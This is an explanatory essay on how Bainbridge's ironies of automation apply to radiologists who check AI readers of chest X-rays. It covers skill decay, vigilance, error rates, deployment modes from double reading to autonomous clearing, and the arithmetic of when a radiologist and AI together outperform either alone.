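# Bainbridge's Ironies of Automation and Radiologists Who Check AI Readings of Chest X-rays

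## Bainbridge's argument and the reading of chest films

The chest X-ray, or chest film, is the most frequently performed imaging examination in the world, and *Commonly Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2022) describes its interpretation as prone to frequent error. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, reads the film and signs a report on it. Some radiologists now work alongside an AI reader, software that takes a chest X-ray and returns findings, probabilities or a draft report. Part of their job is to check a machine, a kind of work that psychologists have studied in factories and cockpits for decades. In 1983 one of those psychologists, Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London, argued that automating an industrial process tends to leave its operator with two tasks that people do badly, watching for rare faults and taking over with skills that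 have faded. It is unclear how far her argument holds for radiologists who check AI readers, and when a radiologist and the software together are more accurate than either alone.

Suppose a patient with a cough has a chest X-ray, the AI reader marks it normal, and a radiologist must sign the report. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes a common arrangement in which the radiologist reviews and edits the software's output before it enters the patient's record, and stays responsible for the final reading. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, an article based on interviews with radiologists, describes the resulting job as evaluating each AI decision, the vast majority of them correct, and finding the rare wrong one. A radiologist who only glances at the film before signing adds little to the AI's reading, while one who reads it from scratch saves no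 time and still has to decide what to do if the two readings differ. Most practice presumably falls somewhere in between, and Bainbridge's paper gives reasons to think this middle course is awkward.

### Bainbridge's premises

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, defines irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Automation is ironic in this sense when, for example, it makes the remaining operator's job harder. The expectation belongs to designers, who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has planned any support for.

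Her argument from there rests on five premises. The numbering is not hers.

1. Automation leaves the operator with monitoring and takeover. The operator watches that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, calls someone more experienced or takes control. The usual name for this is supervisory control: a machine does the task, and a person monitors it and steps in when it fails.

2. Unused skills decay, both manual and cognitive. When experienced operators move a plant's output to a new level, they use few actions and the output moves smoothly. With an inexperienced operator it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who was once experienced and has since spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people retrieve best what they use often. They also acquire this kind of knowledge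 only by using it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

3. A picture of the current state takes time to build. Operators in control of a plant carry in their heads the predictions and decisions they have already made about it, which are more useful than the raw readings. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on minimum information.

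4. People cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge took this from vigilance experiments, citing Mackworth's work of 1950, on visual attention to a source where very little happens. High motivation does not help. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, and then asked who notices when the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log is no answer, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

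5. A person cannot check in real time a system that does the job better than people do. If designers can specify a decision fully, a computer will make it faster than a person, with more factors and more exact criteria. The operator can then only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. But if the computer has the job because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what entitles the operator to reject any of them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task."

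Skill decay, the slow build-up of a mental picture and the half-hour limit are claims about people that experiments can test. The last premise is closer to a piece of logic. It assumes that the decisions come too fast to retrace, and it is strongest if the machine's judgement is better everywhere. If the machine is better on average but worse on some cases that a person can recognise, the person has grounds for overruling it, at least on those cases. Much of the hope for combining radiologists with AI depends on such cases existing.

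When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the situation calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter load, but time spent monitoring has eroded the skill, and clumsy control adds to the load. Frequent alarms at least keep a plant's operators in practice, whereas the most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to intervene. Bainbridge concluded that these systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called perhaps the final irony.

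The people who monitored the automated plants of Bainbridge's day had once run them by hand. She worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If she was right, an automated system can look safe while those people are still working, and a good early record is weak evidence of how safe it will be after they retire.

"Ironies of Automation" is a short paper that contains no experiment of Bainbridge's own. She drew on vigilance research, studies of process operators and pilots, and an anecdote about a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. She did not oppose computer assistance as such, but thought aids are best used when the workload is high. She cited a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway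 and checking the computer added to their work. She also cited Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### What later work made of the paper

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have cited Bainbridge's paper widely. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's influential 1980 paper on flight-deck automation. Strauch had worked for the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and much of the review pairs accidents with sentences from Bainbridge's paper.

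The closest match to Bainbridge's argument is an accident on a cruise ship with 4,454 people on board. The captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system, raised the steering limit to silence its alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate did not know about the settings. When the ship began turning more and more sharply, he switched off the automation and steered by hand, as operators are taught to do. His steering made the swings larger, the ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had warned that an operator who takes over may set the process into oscillation, which is almost exactly what happened. Strauch also describes three airliner crews, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, who left the airspeed to the automatic throttle and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong.

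Investigators' case histories show that a failure can happen but not how often, and Strauch chose these because they fit the argument. An experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which the review also cites, is better evidence on the general point. People in it detected system failures better when they controlled the system manually than when they monitored an automated one.

The overall safety record, meanwhile, improved. In 1983 two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When Strauch wrote, the country's most recent fatal crash of a commercial jet was the one in 2013. Strauch credits more reliable hardware and software, better procedures, closer oversight and better training, but still judges the ironies unresolved. Both can be true, because automation may remove far more errors than it adds even if the errors that remain are of the kind Bainbridge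 described. Evidence that monitoring makes people worse at a task therefore does not by itself show that the whole system got worse.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe what they call the substitution principle, which Bainbridge did not address explicitly. This is the common assumption that a machine can replace one part of a job without changing the rest. It fails wherever the parts interact. When the software marks a film normal, it also changes the rest of the reading, because the radiologist now sees the film with a verdict already attached.

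Recent writing on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, has revived Bainbridge's argument. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) summarizes the research that followed Bainbridge as showing that reliable automation can make people complacent, and that higher levels of automation can leave them "out of the loop", less able to understand what the system is doing or to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts it more briefly: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Taken as a general law, this is a stronger claim than any Bainbridge made, and the accident record gives some reason to test it separately in each line of work.

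### How a radiologist reads a chest film

A chest film shows everything in the X-rays' path on one flat image, including ribs, heart, vessels, lung, skin, and any tubes or wires. Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson (2019), in *A Systematic Approach to Chest Radiographic Analysis*, say interpretation is challenging because structures of different density are superimposed. For example, a small tumour behind a rib overlaps with the rib on the image.

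Some teachers have radiologists read a film in a fixed order. The radiologist first checks the film's technical quality, which covers the patient's position, the penetration of the beam, motion, the volume of air in the lungs, and artefacts. Readers often skip this step, but a shallow breath can look like lung disease, and a rotated patient can hide disease. The radiologist then checks any tubes, lines and pacemakers, followed by the chest wall, the heart and mediastinum (the compartment between the lungs), the hila (where the large vessels and airways enter the lungs), the lungs, the airways, and finally the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and the diaphragm. Other teachers use a different order. Radiology Assistant's *Chest X-Ray*, an online teaching page, starts at the heart and works outwards.

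The radiologist compares all this with a detailed memory of normal anatomy. The right hilum sits lower than the left in 97% of normal films, for instance, so a change in that relationship suggests that one lung has lost volume. Sometimes the only clue is the absence of a normally visible edge. Harmless variants can also look like disease. A sunken breastbone, for example, can cast a vague opacity over the right lung that resembles a diseased middle lobe. Earlier films help a great deal, since a lung mass that has not changed in many years is not lung cancer.

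Radiologists' eyes don't follow the checklist item by item, though it describes good discipline. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, a review of eye-tracking research, sets out a model with three phases: an overall impression, a focused search of details, and a decision. In the first phase, expert radiologists can correctly pick out abnormal images within about a quarter of a second.

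Eye tracking also shows where readings go wrong. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, describe an early study in which Kundel and Nodine recorded the gaze of radiologists who were searching chest films for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. They sorted the errors by where the eyes had been:

- In about 30% of errors the radiologist never looked at the nodule.
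- In about 25% the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it, but for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers took as a failure to recognise it.
- In the remaining 45% the gaze stayed longer than that, and the radiologist still did not report the nodule.

The 600-millisecond threshold is a convention, and a long look does not prove that the radiologist consciously considered the spot and dismissed it. The distinction still matters for what software could do. An AI mark on a nodule might help a radiologist who would never have looked there, but it is less clear that it would help one who looked and judged the spot harmless. When the AI marks a film as normal, it gives the radiologist no specific spot to check.

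Estimates of how often radiologists err vary widely, and much of the gap could come from whether they cover all examinations or only abnormal ones. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* cites an estimate that radiologists err on 33% of abnormal chest examinations, mostly because of how they inspect the image rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Knowable Magazine gives an error rate of 3 to 5% for diagnostic images in general. If one examination in ten is abnormal and radiologists err on a third of those, they err on about 3% of all examinations, even if they raise no false alarms.

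Missed findings cluster in certain places. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* lists the top of the lung, the angle between heart and diaphragm, the areas beside the hila and the aorta, and the bones, and attributes 7% of radiological diagnostic errors to such blind spots. *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?* cites reports that more than half of newly diagnosed lung cancer patients had detectable abnormalities on earlier chest films or CT scans. Hindsight inflates that figure somewhat, because reviewers who know where the cancer was found can look there first.

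For many findings there is also no definitive test. A biopsy can show whether a nodule was cancer, but a faint patch of pneumonia may clear up without anyone confirming that it was there. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference standard, such as a later CT scan or an expert panel's reading, to serve as the right answer for each film. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, a 2021 study of emergency films, used the consensus of board-certified radiologists. Against that standard, radiology trainees potentially missed roughly 20 to 30% of cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around the lung). The study counted a case as potentially missed if no trainee saw the finding and at least one board-certified radiologist did. Some of those "misses" may therefore be one specialist's false alarm, and there is no way to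 tell which from the films alone.

### What an AI reader returns

Some AI readers locate abnormalities on a chest film, and others draft the report. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared software that finds and localises lung nodules, pneumothorax, abnormalities of the mediastinum and other abnormalities of the chest. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the FDA has given Breakthrough status to Aidoc's First Read, which analyses a chest film and generates preliminary report text. This status speeds up review but is not itself permission to sell. Radiologists check marks against the image when they use the first kind of software and edit text when they use the second, and the text does not show what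 the software has left out.

Software also misses some kinds of findings. In *Performance of artificial intelligence-based software for the automatic detection of lung lesions*, a 2023 study of patients with suspected lung cancer, the AI reader detected 264 nodules and missed 67. The missed nodules were smaller and more often lay where structures overlap, especially over the vessels of the hila. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* reports similar trouble for a newer system, which missed small cavities and faint scarring behind the collarbones and upper ribs, and widening of the mediastinum on rotated or poorly inflated films. Radiologists find these places hard to read too, and a second look by either the radiologist or the software adds little when both miss the same films.

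However, the radiologist and the AI do not have the same information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the radiologist may have contextual information that the AI lacks.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the rest

The software usually gives each film a score for how likely a finding is, then marks the film abnormal if the score is at or above a decision threshold and normal if it is below. In a hypothetical example, an AI reader processes 1,000 films, 100 of which have a finding according to the reference standard.

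| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks abnormal | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| AI marks normal | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of films that have the finding, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of films with the finding that the software marks abnormal, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The other 10 are false negatives, or misses. Specificity is the share of films without the finding that the software marks normal, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. The other 180 are false positives, or false alarms.

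Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary on medical AI, credits a chest X-ray system named ChestLink with 99.9% sensitivity. That is impressive only if its specificity is also decent, because software that marked every film abnormal would have 100% sensitivity. The share of films marked correctly can also mislead. It is 81% in the table, but a program that marked every film normal would reach 90% without detecting any disease.

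A radiologist reading a film marked normal needs to know how often that mark is wrong. Of the 730 films marked normal, 10 are wrong, or one in 73. If prevalence falls to 1% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 10 of 1,000 films have the finding. The software misses one of them and correctly marks 792 others normal, so one in 793 films marked normal is a miss. The errors that the radiologist is there to catch have become rarer because the disease is rarer, although the software is no better than before. Alarms are also less likely to be correct, with about one in 23 right at 1% prevalence, compared with one in three at 10%.

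Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the threshold is lowered until the software catches 98 of the 100 findings in the table's 1,000 films, it might mark only 450 of the 900 other films normal, which gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 50%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which can't be determined from any accuracy measure.

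Researchers compare readers without fixing a threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under that curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen film with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. If straight lines join the two settings above to the ends of the curve, the invented software has an AUC of about 0.87. This measures how well the scores rank films, not where the hospital has set the threshold or how many of the films marked normal have the finding.

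## When a radiologist who uses AI is a supervisor

How far a radiologist who uses an AI reader is exercising supervisory control depends mostly on when the radiologist sees the software's output. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of the field, arranges the usual ways of working on a scale from low to high AI autonomy. As autonomy increases, the radiologist reads less and supervises more, until the software signs some reports by itself and nobody looks at those films.

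### Four ways of working

At the low end, the radiologist reads the film and reaches a conclusion before seeing the software's findings. In one design, the software compares the finished report with its own findings and raises an alert only if they differ. This is nearly the reverse of supervisory control, because the software checks the radiologist, and the radiologist has to judge the software only when they disagree. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, a clinic in Kaunas uses software for double reading of X-rays. Dailypharm reported in September 2026 that the Korean company Deepnoid was presenting research on a similar approach.

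The output can also appear during the reading, as marks on the image. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, works this way. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that European customers use the same underlying model to analyse more than 2.8 million examinations a year. A radiologist who looks over the whole film before turning to the marks is still mainly reading it, while one who goes straight to the marks is mainly checking the software.

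Software that drafts a report does the whole task first. In *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026), the head of a company that makes such software says the radiologist's job becomes "just QA-ing, making edits, and reviewing statements" (QA is quality assurance). As of June 2026 the FDA had authorised none of these products, but some American practices were using them in research studies. However, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026) reported in June that South Korea's regulator had approved M4CXR, which drafts chest X-ray reports. By September the company had a contract with a 1,050-bed university hospital, according to *DEEPNOID Inc. Supplies AI X-Ray Report Generation Solution* (Kim, 2026).

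In the most extreme case, ChestLink reports and signs off films that it finds normal, with no radiologist reading them, and sends the rest to the worklist, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. It has European certification for this use, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*, and the Kaunas clinic uses it for preventive health checks. Someone may audit the system as a whole, but no one supervises its reading of each film it clears.

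American rules make this last arrangement much harder. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the FDA requires a physician to read the scan and sign the chart when the software only assists, and holds software that works alone to a stricter standard. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed.

Some software only puts urgent films at the top of the worklist. A radiologist still reads every film, though its place in the list may already indicate what the software found.

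### Use and accuracy in 2026

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found that 75% of British radiology departments use AI in some capacity. In 58% of departments it helps radiologists interpret images, in 26% it prioritises scans, and in 11% it drafts reports. These figures cover all imaging, so the share that uses AI on chest films could be much lower. A department can also own software that many of its radiologists seldom use. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* reports that 57% of the 708 radiologists surveyed across 50 countries in 2025 did not use AI routinely.

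In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI reader on 63,083 adult chest films from five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service over twelve months. The trial was silent, meaning the software's output played no part in the patients' care. Working alone, the software marked 80% of the films abnormal and the rest normal. Its sensitivity for abnormal films was 97%, but its specificity was only 35%.

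The software is cautious and raises many false alarms. Of the 50,661 films it marked abnormal, only 57% were abnormal, so more than 21,000 were false alarms. Serious errors were much rarer among the 12,422 films it marked normal. Experts reviewed the cases in which the software and the radiologists' reports disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues report this as 0.05% of all films, but among the films marked normal, the rate is about one in 400. The true rate may be higher, because this review could not catch findings that both the software and the reporting radiologist missed.

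A sensitivity of 97% for "abnormal" is also weak evidence of how well the software detects any single finding. Software can mark a film abnormal because of an enlarged heart and miss a nodule on the same film. The AI reader in the 2023 study of lung lesions missed about one nodule in five.

An AI reader's performance also varies from place to place. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites drops of as much as 20 percentage points when researchers test software on films from other hospitals, but *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) cites studies in which AI matched radiologists in regions with a lot of tuberculosis. A radiologist therefore can't learn an AI reader's accuracy once and rely on it everywhere.

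### Where the plant and the reading room differ

Judging only from how each arrangement works, and leaving experiments aside, Bainbridge's premises carry over roughly like this:

| Premise | AI after the reading | AI during the reading | AI draft | Film cleared by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job becomes monitoring and takeover | No, the radiologist reads first | Partly | Yes | Nobody monitors the film |
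| Unused skills decay | Little reason to expect it | Possible | Most likely here | Possible for judging normal films |
| A picture of the current state takes time to build | Mostly lapses | Mostly lapses | Mostly lapses | Mostly lapses |
| People cannot watch for long for rare events | Little to watch for | Applies to what the AI left unmarked | Applies to what the draft left out | Applies to whoever audits the system |
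| A person cannot check a better system | Arises when the two disagree | Arises at each mark | Arises throughout | Nobody checks the film |

The biggest difference from plant control is that a chest film doesn't change while the radiologist works. An operator who takes over a plant has to stabilise something that is moving, as the second mate on the cruise ship did, and may have to act before working out what is happening. A radiologist who discards a draft still has the same image. Bainbridge thought automatic shut-down was the straightforward solution wherever shutting down was simple and cheap. A radiologist can do something roughly equivalent by ignoring the software and reading the film.

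The premise about the current state still applies a little. It takes time to look through earlier films and find out why a doctor ordered this one, and a radiologist who has skimmed a draft may not have done either. Intensive care comes closest to a process that somebody has to follow, because a patient there may have a new film every day.

Bainbridge's point about skill decay applies more easily to radiologists, at least in principle. She wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent", and a radiologist who edits AI drafts all day could be in a similar position. One of her remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Radiologists who read each film themselves before seeing the AI's output get that practice on every film.

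Bainbridge also worried that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Software that clears films automatically could do this to radiologists, but the effect would have been modest in the British trial. If the software had removed every film it marked normal, the share of abnormal films on the worklist would have risen from about 47% to 57%.

The half-hour limit on attention is harder to apply to radiologists, because they have to act on every film. They also have plenty to correct with software like the one in the trial, since 43% of its alarms are false. Misses are rare, at about one in 400 films marked normal, but they come up during active work. Only experiments can settle whether attention fades in such work as it does when someone watches a dial that rarely moves.

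Only part of Bainbridge's "impossible task" applies to a radiologist checking an AI reading of a chest X-ray. The radiologist can read the whole film and compare answers, while a plant operator could not do the same for a stream of control decisions in real time. But the radiologist still cannot follow how the software got its answer. Bainbridge wanted computers to use methods that their operators could follow if the operators had to check them. The neural networks in AI readers typically do not show how they reached a decision, according to Knowable Magazine.

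The other part concerns authority, and here she seems to have been right. Suppose the software marks a faint spot and the radiologist sees nothing there. Reading the film again may not help, because the software could be detecting something people cannot see. Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, described the problem to Knowable Magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something". A radiologist who has good reason to think the software is better at judging such spots has little basis for rejecting the mark.

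Bainbridge also wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously. The FDA has a similar requirement for software that will work alone. Its maker must show that it will reject scans that are blurry or beyond its capabilities. Errors in AI-drafted reports tend to be hard to notice, because a sentence that puts a finding in the wrong place reads just as confidently as a correct one. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten models that draft reports, told Palmer that they are weak at measuring and locating findings and can still invent some.

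### The checking dilemma

To check the AI properly, a radiologist has to read the X-ray unaided and then compare the two readings, so a proper check takes at least as long as an unaided reading. A faster check has to skip something, most obviously the areas the software did not mark. The radiologist then looks mainly at the marked areas, so the second opinion loses the independence that made it useful.

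The invented AI reader misses 10 of 100 findings. If a radiologist reads every film in full and catches 7 of those 10, the two together miss 3. If the radiologist just glances at the films the AI marked normal and catches 1, they miss 9. That is only one fewer than the software misses alone, even though a doctor has signed every report.

The British trial gives an idea of how much work a full check takes. Suppose a full reading takes one minute. Reading all 12,422 films marked normal would then take about 207 hours and find the 31 significant misses, which is nearly seven hours of work for each. A ten-second glance at each film would cut the total to about 35 hours. We can't tell from the trial how many of the 31 a glance would catch, but most were subtle or overlapping lesions, which a glance would probably miss.

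Each false alarm takes less effort to check, because a mark shows the radiologist where to look, but there are far more of them. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to track down every detection and decide whether it is true. In the British census, 15% of clinical directors whose departments use AI for interpretation reported that it had increased workload, and 13% reported that it had reduced it. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slowed the reporting of acute stroke scans, because the radiologist had to check its answer, often concluded that it was wrong, and then had to explain this in the report. Checking AI readings of chest X-rays adds the same extra step, which made performance worse in the study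 by Ephrath that Bainbridge cited.

Radiologists spend time writing as well as looking, so one who reads the film in full could still save some time with a draft report, if editing it takes less time than dictating. Drafts do seem to save time. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company statement, reports a 49% cut in reporting time in a pilot study, and AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a saving of 14 seconds per film. Neither figure separates writing from looking, so some of the saving could come from checking the film less thoroughly. That would not necessarily make the reports less accurate. In a preliminary company study described in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), reviewers found clinically significant discrepancies in 3.3% of chest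 X-ray reports written with drafts and 4.8% of those written without.

The arrangements at the two ends of the scale avoid the dilemma by giving up one of the two benefits. If radiologists read the film before seeing the AI's output, their reading stays independent, and the department accepts the extra time. Letting the software clear films by itself saves all the reading time on those films, but nobody checks them. The dilemma is sharpest when the AI marks films or drafts reports, because the department hopes to both save time and get a second opinion.

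### What radiologists know that the software does not

Radiologists' jobs involve much more than monitoring, so they might object to being called monitors. According to the census, British consultants spend only about 48% of their time on reporting, and the rest on things like meetings about patients, advice to other doctors and teaching. But this division of time doesn't show what happens while they are checking the AI's reading of a film.

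A better version of the objection is that radiologists can use more information than the software. They can find out the patient's history and open earlier films. Oxipit, the company that developed ChestLink, concedes in *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* that an AI application focuses only on the X-ray image. The extra information bears on the question of authority because it gives the radiologist a reason to overrule software that is better on average. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages. Anyone who knows about the operation can dismiss that label, even if they are no better than the model at finding haemorrhages.

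The context can be very informative. In *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), a model given only the stated reason for the X-ray had an average AUC of 0.749, compared with 0.694 for a model given two images, although the paper's image models were weak.

However, the model with the highest AUC in the same study, 0.787, had both the images and the stated reason, so software can use this information too. Harrison.ai's draft software, which is still investigational, already takes in earlier images, clinical history and old reports. The radiologist's advantage over such a system would have to come from information missing from the record, or from making better use of the record.

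Even where the software is given only one image, the patient's history helps catch the software's mistakes only if it changes how the radiologist reads the film. Knowing that a patient smokes and has lost weight is a good reason to search the top of the lungs again, but it does not make a nodule behind a rib easier to see. A radiologist who signs after a quick look may not have opened the earlier films, in which case they don't help catch the software's mistake.

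## What makes a combination better than both members

A radiologist who overrules the AI sometimes corrects an error, as with the surgical staples labelled as haemorrhage, and sometimes rejects a label that was right. The two together are more accurate than the AI alone only if the corrections outnumber the wrong rejections.

### Complementarity, augmentation and appropriate reliance

A radiologist and an AI reader show complementarity if together they are more accurate than either is alone, on the same cases and by the same measure. Augmentation is a weaker condition that only requires the combination to be more accurate than the radiologist alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 85% of films correctly, the AI 90%, and the two together 88%. The combination shows augmentation but not complementarity, and a hospital that cared only about accuracy would do better to use the AI alone.

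Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call complementarity "human-AI synergy" in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They first called augmentation "weak synergy". According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee objected that by this standard people also have synergy with Google, Word and Photoshop, and suggested "augmentation" instead.

Augmentation can still be the right goal. Where the law or an insurer requires a radiologist to read every film, the hospital can't use the AI alone, so the useful comparison is between a radiologist with the AI and one without it.

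Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and disregarding it when it is wrong. The term describes the radiologist's behavior, not the accuracy of the result. Nobody manages this every time, so Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set a threshold. A person relies appropriately if they adopt the AI's answer more often than not when only the AI is right, and keep their own answer more often than not when only they are right. Meeting this threshold does not guarantee complementarity.

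### The eight patterns

Campagner and colleagues consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film shows a pneumothorax. The radiologist answers unaided, then sees the AI's answer, then makes a final decision. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The codes below list the radiologist's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

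| Code | Radiologist | AI | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Both were right and the answer stood |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | The radiologist abandoned a correct shared answer |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | The radiologist overruled an AI error |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the radiologist |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the radiologist |
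| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The radiologist overruled a correct AI reading |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The radiologist abandoned a wrong shared answer |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both were wrong and the answer stood |

Let N(101) be the number of films with pattern 101, and so on. The final decision is right in the four patterns that end in 1, and the AI is right in the four with 1 in the middle. Patterns 111 and 011 belong to both groups, so they cancel when we subtract the AI's correct answers from the final correct answers:

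Gain over the AI = [N(101) + N(001)] − [N(010) + N(110)]

In words, the gain is the number of AI errors put right minus the number of correct AI readings spoiled. The same subtraction for the radiologist gives:

Gain over the radiologist = [N(011) + N(001)] − [N(100) + N(110)]

Campagner and colleagues define two conditions for cases where the radiologist and the AI disagree. Human correction holds if the radiologist is right more often than wrong when the final decision follows the radiologist, that is, if N(101) > N(010). Algorithmic correction holds if the AI is right more often than wrong when the final decision follows the AI, that is, if N(011) > N(100).

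They also assume what they call agreement, meaning that if the radiologist and the AI give the same answer, that answer is the final decision. Patterns 001 and 110 then never occur. Their Theorem 1 states that, under agreement, a combination shows complementarity exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. This follows because the two gains reduce to N(101) − N(010) and N(011) − N(100), and complementarity requires both to be positive. If the AI is more accurate than the radiologist, human correction is enough, since a combination that beats the AI also beats the radiologist.

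Campagner and colleagues conclude that success depends less on how accurate each member is than on how they settle disagreements. That seems only partly right, because accuracy also affects which disagreements arise. The AI's accuracy minus the radiologist's equals the share of films that only the AI gets right minus the share that only the radiologist gets right. So if the AI is much more accurate, it will be right in far more of their disagreements than the radiologist is, however well the radiologist chooses between the two answers.

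### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

In an invented example, a radiologist and an AI each read the same 1,000 films. The vendor then replaces the AI with a better version, but the radiologist's own accuracy stays the same.

| | Original AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 840 |
| Only the AI right | 100 | 130 |
| Only the radiologist right | 50 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 20 |
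| Radiologist alone | 85% | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% | 97% |
| Best possible choice between the two | 95% | 98% |

If the radiologist keeps every answer the AI agrees with, only the disagreements matter. With the original AI, suppose the radiologist keeps their own answer on 60% of the 50 films where only they are right, which corrects 30 AI errors. To beat the AI, they must overrule it on fewer than 30 of the 100 films where only the AI is right, so they must accept its answer on more than 70% of those films. Augmentation is much easier, since they need to accept the AI's answer on just over 20% of them.

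A radiologist who yields to the AI in 65% of those cases relies on it appropriately by the definition above. The final decisions are right on 895 films, 45 more than the radiologist gets right alone but five fewer than the AI does.

With the improved AI, the radiologist is right and the AI wrong on only ten films. A radiologist who keeps their own reading on 60% of these corrects six errors. To beat the AI alone, they must override it on fewer than six of the 130 films where the AI is right and they are wrong, which means yielding on more than 95% of them. A radiologist who yielded on 80% of such films with both versions would have gone from 910 correct films to 950, while the AI alone went from 900 to 970. The combination would have improved but fallen from ten films ahead of the AI to twenty behind.

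There is a general rule behind these figures. Under agreement, the combination beats the AI if

(share of own correct answers kept) ÷ (share of correct AI readings spoiled) > (films only the AI gets right) ÷ (films only the radiologist gets right)

The left side measures how well the radiologist tells good overrides from bad ones, and it equals 1 for someone who overrides at random. The right side is 2 for the original AI and 13 for the improved one. Improving the AI therefore requires the radiologist to be more than six times as discerning as before.

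Bainbridge's "impossible task" is checking a system that is better at the job. For example, with the improved AI, the radiologist is wrong in 13 of every 14 disagreements, so a general feeling that the AI has made a mistake is a poor reason to overrule it.

The combination can still beat the AI. Suppose the radiologist defers to the AI except on films with a recognisable cause of AI error, such as the staples, and that this corrects the AI on three of the ten films but wrongly overrules it on one of the 130. The combination then gets 972 films right, two more than the AI alone. This radiologist would fail the test for appropriate reliance, having kept only 30% of their own correct answers, but the combination would still achieve complementarity. Somebody would have to look at all 1,000 films to get those two extra films right.

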